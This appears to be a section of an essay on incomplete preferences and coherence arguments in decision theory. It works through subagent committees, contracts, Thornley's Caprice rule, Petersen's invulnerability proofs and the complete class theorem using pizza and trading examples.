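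| Policy | First member's expected gain | Second member's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only (−1, +3) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept only (+3, −1) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept either offer | 1 | 1 |

If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 1. Maximising any weighting between 1:3 and 3:1 would lead to the same policy. Refusing (−1, +3) makes sense only if the first member's weight is at least three times the second's, and refusing (+3, −1) only if it is at most a third of it. No single global weighting therefore justifies both refusals, although a different local weighting justifies each.

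The members may still find it hard to agree, because each loses 0.5 by giving up its veto, whether or not the other does the same. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by keeping its veto although both would gain if both gave theirs up. According to a 2023 post that makes this comparison, groups are likely to escape more easily when their members are alike or have learned to trust one another, as the parts of one person's mind might.

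### Contracts between members

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell withdraw the earlier claim and argue that a committee has a reason to become a single utility maximiser. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a swap.

| Pizza | David's score | John's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. We can't describe the two of them with a utility function that treats their disagreements as ties. Anchovy would then tie with both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would have to tie with each other, even though both people prefer pepperoni.

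Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom, which they can swap for anchovy, or anchovy, which they can swap for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David's expected value rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2. Without the vetoes, they rank all three pizzas, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

The contract may need to be randomised. If the chance of a swap to pepperoni is three in four, giving up both vetoes lowers David's expected score from 2.5 to 2.25. Suppose instead that David draws lots when they sign, and gives up his veto with probability one third. The chance of ending with anchovy is then the same as it was without a contract, and a quarter of the total probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni. David's expected score rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

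Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever an agent prefers B to A but can't compare C with either of them. If no three of its options are related in this way, they fall into ranked groups, where the agent can't compare some options within a group but can compare any two from different groups. A utility function can then describe its choices. A committee that keeps making contracts until no more are worthwhile should therefore end up with a utility function, though its members still have to bargain over which one. A commenter pointed out that this gives only a ranking of outcomes. To get an expected-utility maximiser, we also need conditions such as independence.

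### What the contracts need

John and David have to agree about how likely each swap is. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities for their contract that both find attractive, although they might find a bet they both like, as Alice and Bob did with the cake.

They also need some foresight. In the example, John and David never accept a worse pizza to swap it for a better one later, yet they sign a contract because of what it will do for them later. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd. It would make sense if someone else, such as a designer, set the pair's preferences beforehand, or if John and David valued each pizza partly by what they could swap it for. If many vegetarians want to exchange sausage pizza for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth having even to someone who dislikes it. Its value will then change as time runs out or they learn more, so the contract has to specify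 a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

The swaps must also have some chance of happening. If nobody will ever offer John and David pepperoni for their anchovy, John gains nothing from David's promise not to veto that swap.

Finally, the members must be able to reach a deal and keep to it. Commenters under *Why Not Subagents?* pointed out that contracts can be expensive, and that even free ones may fail when the parties have private information. One commenter imagined two people on a desert island, with a chance that a boat will come and rescue only one of them. Neither will promise to give up the place, and the commenter expected bargaining to break down and one to kill the other. They could agree to draw lots, which would give each an equal chance of getting the place, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

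### Planning without a veto

Thornley thinks the veto rule causes the problem, and that an agent can avoid it without completing its preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* discusses a money pump aimed at agents with incomplete preferences. The agent starts with A, which it can't compare with B. It swaps A for B, then B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

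However, the agent's preferences didn't require it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a rule that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent can still swap A for B, but it then keeps B. The rule never requires the agent to choose something it likes less, because it has no preference between B and A−.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book uses money pumps to defend the standard axioms, objected that an agent holding B has no reason to reject A−, even if it could have had A earlier, because A is no longer available. His objection relies on the same premise as Hammond's argument, that earlier parts of a decision tree don't matter to later choices. Thornley replied that his purposes require only that capable agents might follow such a rule, whether or not rationality gives them a reason to. This seems a fair reply if the aim is to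 predict how agents will behave, but it leaves open whether they should behave that way.

In reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley proposed a more general rule called Caprice. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every one of its utility functions and better on at least one, then picks arbitrarily from the sequences that remain. Agents who follow Caprice don't need a contract in either of the earlier examples. If John and David have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy and then pepperoni, they can't stay with mushroom. If the committee in the two-offer example compares policies by their expected gains, it can't refuse both offers.

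Wentworth answered that agents usually don't know which trades they will be offered. When John and David get the chance to swap mushroom for anchovy, they may have no idea whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Thornley replied that they can give that offer a probability and treat the swap as a gamble.

This led to a disagreement about when one gamble is better than another. Suppose an agent can keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, it has an even chance of then being able to trade B for A+, a slightly better version of A. One commenter argued that keeping A must be a mistake, because swapping leaves the agent with either A+, which is better than A, or B, which is no worse than A.

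Thornley rejected this principle because it leads in a circle. By the commenter's reasoning, the agent should prefer

- B to a coin toss between B− and A+,
- that coin toss to A,
- A to a coin toss between A− and B+, and
- that coin toss to B.

In each comparison, the first option is better if the coin lands one way, and the agent can't compare the two options if it lands the other way. An agent that compares expected scores avoids the circle. Suppose A scores (0, 10), A+ scores (0, 11) and B scores (10, 0). An even chance of A+ or B has an expected score of (5, 5.5), which isn't a Pareto improvement on A, so the agent can keep A.

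Thornley also doubts that a far-sighted designer would always want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would later lead to A+, and the other half, choosing A would later lead to B+, but the agent can't tell which case it is in. Always choosing A misses A+ half the time, and always choosing B misses B+ half the time. Tossing a coin also misses an improvement half the time, so the designer can't reduce that chance by telling the agent which to choose.

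### A theorem that starts with utilities

As Thornley describes the complete class theorem, an agent's policy is not dominated by any other if and only if it maximises expected utility under a prior that gives every set of circumstances a positive probability. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive within each set of circumstances, so it can't show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid dominated policies.

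A commenter replied that any plain-English statement of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions, but shared Thornley's doubts about completeness. Thornley's objection clearly applies to a committee, because the theorem requires a single number in each environment and a committee has a separate score for each member.

The theorem still applies if we give each member a separate column in each environment. Suppose a trader cares about money and free time but can't say how to trade one for the other. If the summer can be dry or wet, there are four columns: money if dry, free time if dry, money if wet and free time if wet. If the trader can mix policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the four.

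But those four weights may not amount to a prior and a utility function. In a dry summer the trader might give up three units of free time for one of money, and in a wet summer three units of money for one of free time. These choices can be Pareto-optimal in the four columns, since a gain in a wet summer can't make up for a loss in a dry one. The first is optimal only if money has at least three times the weight of free time, and the second only if the reverse holds. A single utility function would use the same exchange rate in both summers, whatever the probabilities of the weather.

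Nau derived a similar result from axioms in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. Removing completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves a set of expected utilities instead of one, and in some of them the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. Nau had to strengthen another axiom to represent the agent entirely by pairs of ordinary probabilities and utilities. So without completeness we still get something like weights, but not always the prior that people usually want from the complete class theorem.

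### Petersen's mule

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), developed Thornley's idea into a set of proofs. At each step, the agent can follow any plan that is acceptable to it now and that it didn't earlier consider strictly worse than another. Petersen shows that such an agent never follows a plan when it could have followed one it strictly preferred, even if it is uncertain about what will happen. The agent's preferences need not be complete, or even transitive, as long as they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.

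The proofs cover several ways of planning. An agent that makes a new plan at every step is safe if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards from the end of the decision tree doesn't need this condition.

Petersen also considers whether an agent like this gradually turns into a utility maximiser. Each time it chooses between options it can't compare, it may rule out some of its later choices, until it acts as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either direction. An agent's past choices don't show which other options it would have found acceptable.

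This argument covers plans for possibilities the agent has considered. Petersen proves that when the agent meets possibilities it had never thought of, its later choices can complete its preferences only to a limited extent, which depends on how many options it can't compare with one another. If it meets no new options, its choices don't complete its preferences at all.

A commenter under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought this only moved the problem to the beginning, with the agent completing its preferences at "timestep zero". Petersen and the commenter may be talking about different things. Picking a plan leaves the mule's preferences as incomplete as before, but its behaviour from then on may look just like that of a mule that prefers hay.

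### One decision tree or several

The complete class theorem helps separate these two claims. It implies that if an agent can randomise between its plans, every Pareto-optimal plan in a single decision tree is optimal under some weighting, whether the agent follows Caprice or signs contracts.

For example, suppose the pizza agent tosses a coin between pepperoni, at (1, 0), and mushroom, at (0, 1). On another evening, it tosses a coin between pepperoni and a better mushroom pizza, at (0, 1.2). Thornley expects this sort of behaviour from an agent with a gap. The agent prefers the better mushroom pizza to the ordinary one, but it can't compare either with pepperoni.

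If the agent knows it will face one of these menus, with equal chances, planning to toss a coin for either menu has an expected score of (0.5, 0.55). Choosing pepperoni from the first menu and mushroom from the second scores (0.5, 0.6), which is a Pareto improvement, so an agent that plans using these expected scores can't plan to toss a coin for both. It still has several acceptable plans, including always choosing pepperoni or always choosing mushroom, so Petersen is right that it doesn't need to complete its preferences first. But by the earlier proof for situations faced together, each acceptable plan has a single weighting that supports both of its choices.

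If the agent doesn't expect the second menu, it can toss a coin on both evenings without making a mistake in either decision tree. The first toss needs equal weights, and the second needs the weight on pepperoni to be 1.2 times the weight on mushroom. Neither Caprice nor Petersen's rule requires the agent to keep the same weights from one tree to the next. The theorem about reflectively stable leaders connects separate situations only by assuming that leaders choose successors like themselves.

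This makes Thornley's reply to Wentworth less helpful to an agent that wants to keep the gaps in its preferences. The agent can avoid dominated plans by assigning probabilities to possible future trades, but this also puts those trades in the same decision tree, where a single weighting must support them all. The more trades an agent plans for, the more its behaviour will resemble a utility maximiser's.

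An agent that doesn't anticipate later offers can lose more than one that does. Suppose the committee is offered (−1, +3) this year and (+3, −1) next year, and doesn't expect the second offer when it gets the first. If it refuses both, it ends with (0, 0), when accepting both would have given it (2, 2). Thornley's rule about options the agent has turned down doesn't prevent this, because when the second offer comes, the committee can reach only (3, −1) or (0, 0), and neither is worse for both members than the (−1, +3) it refused.
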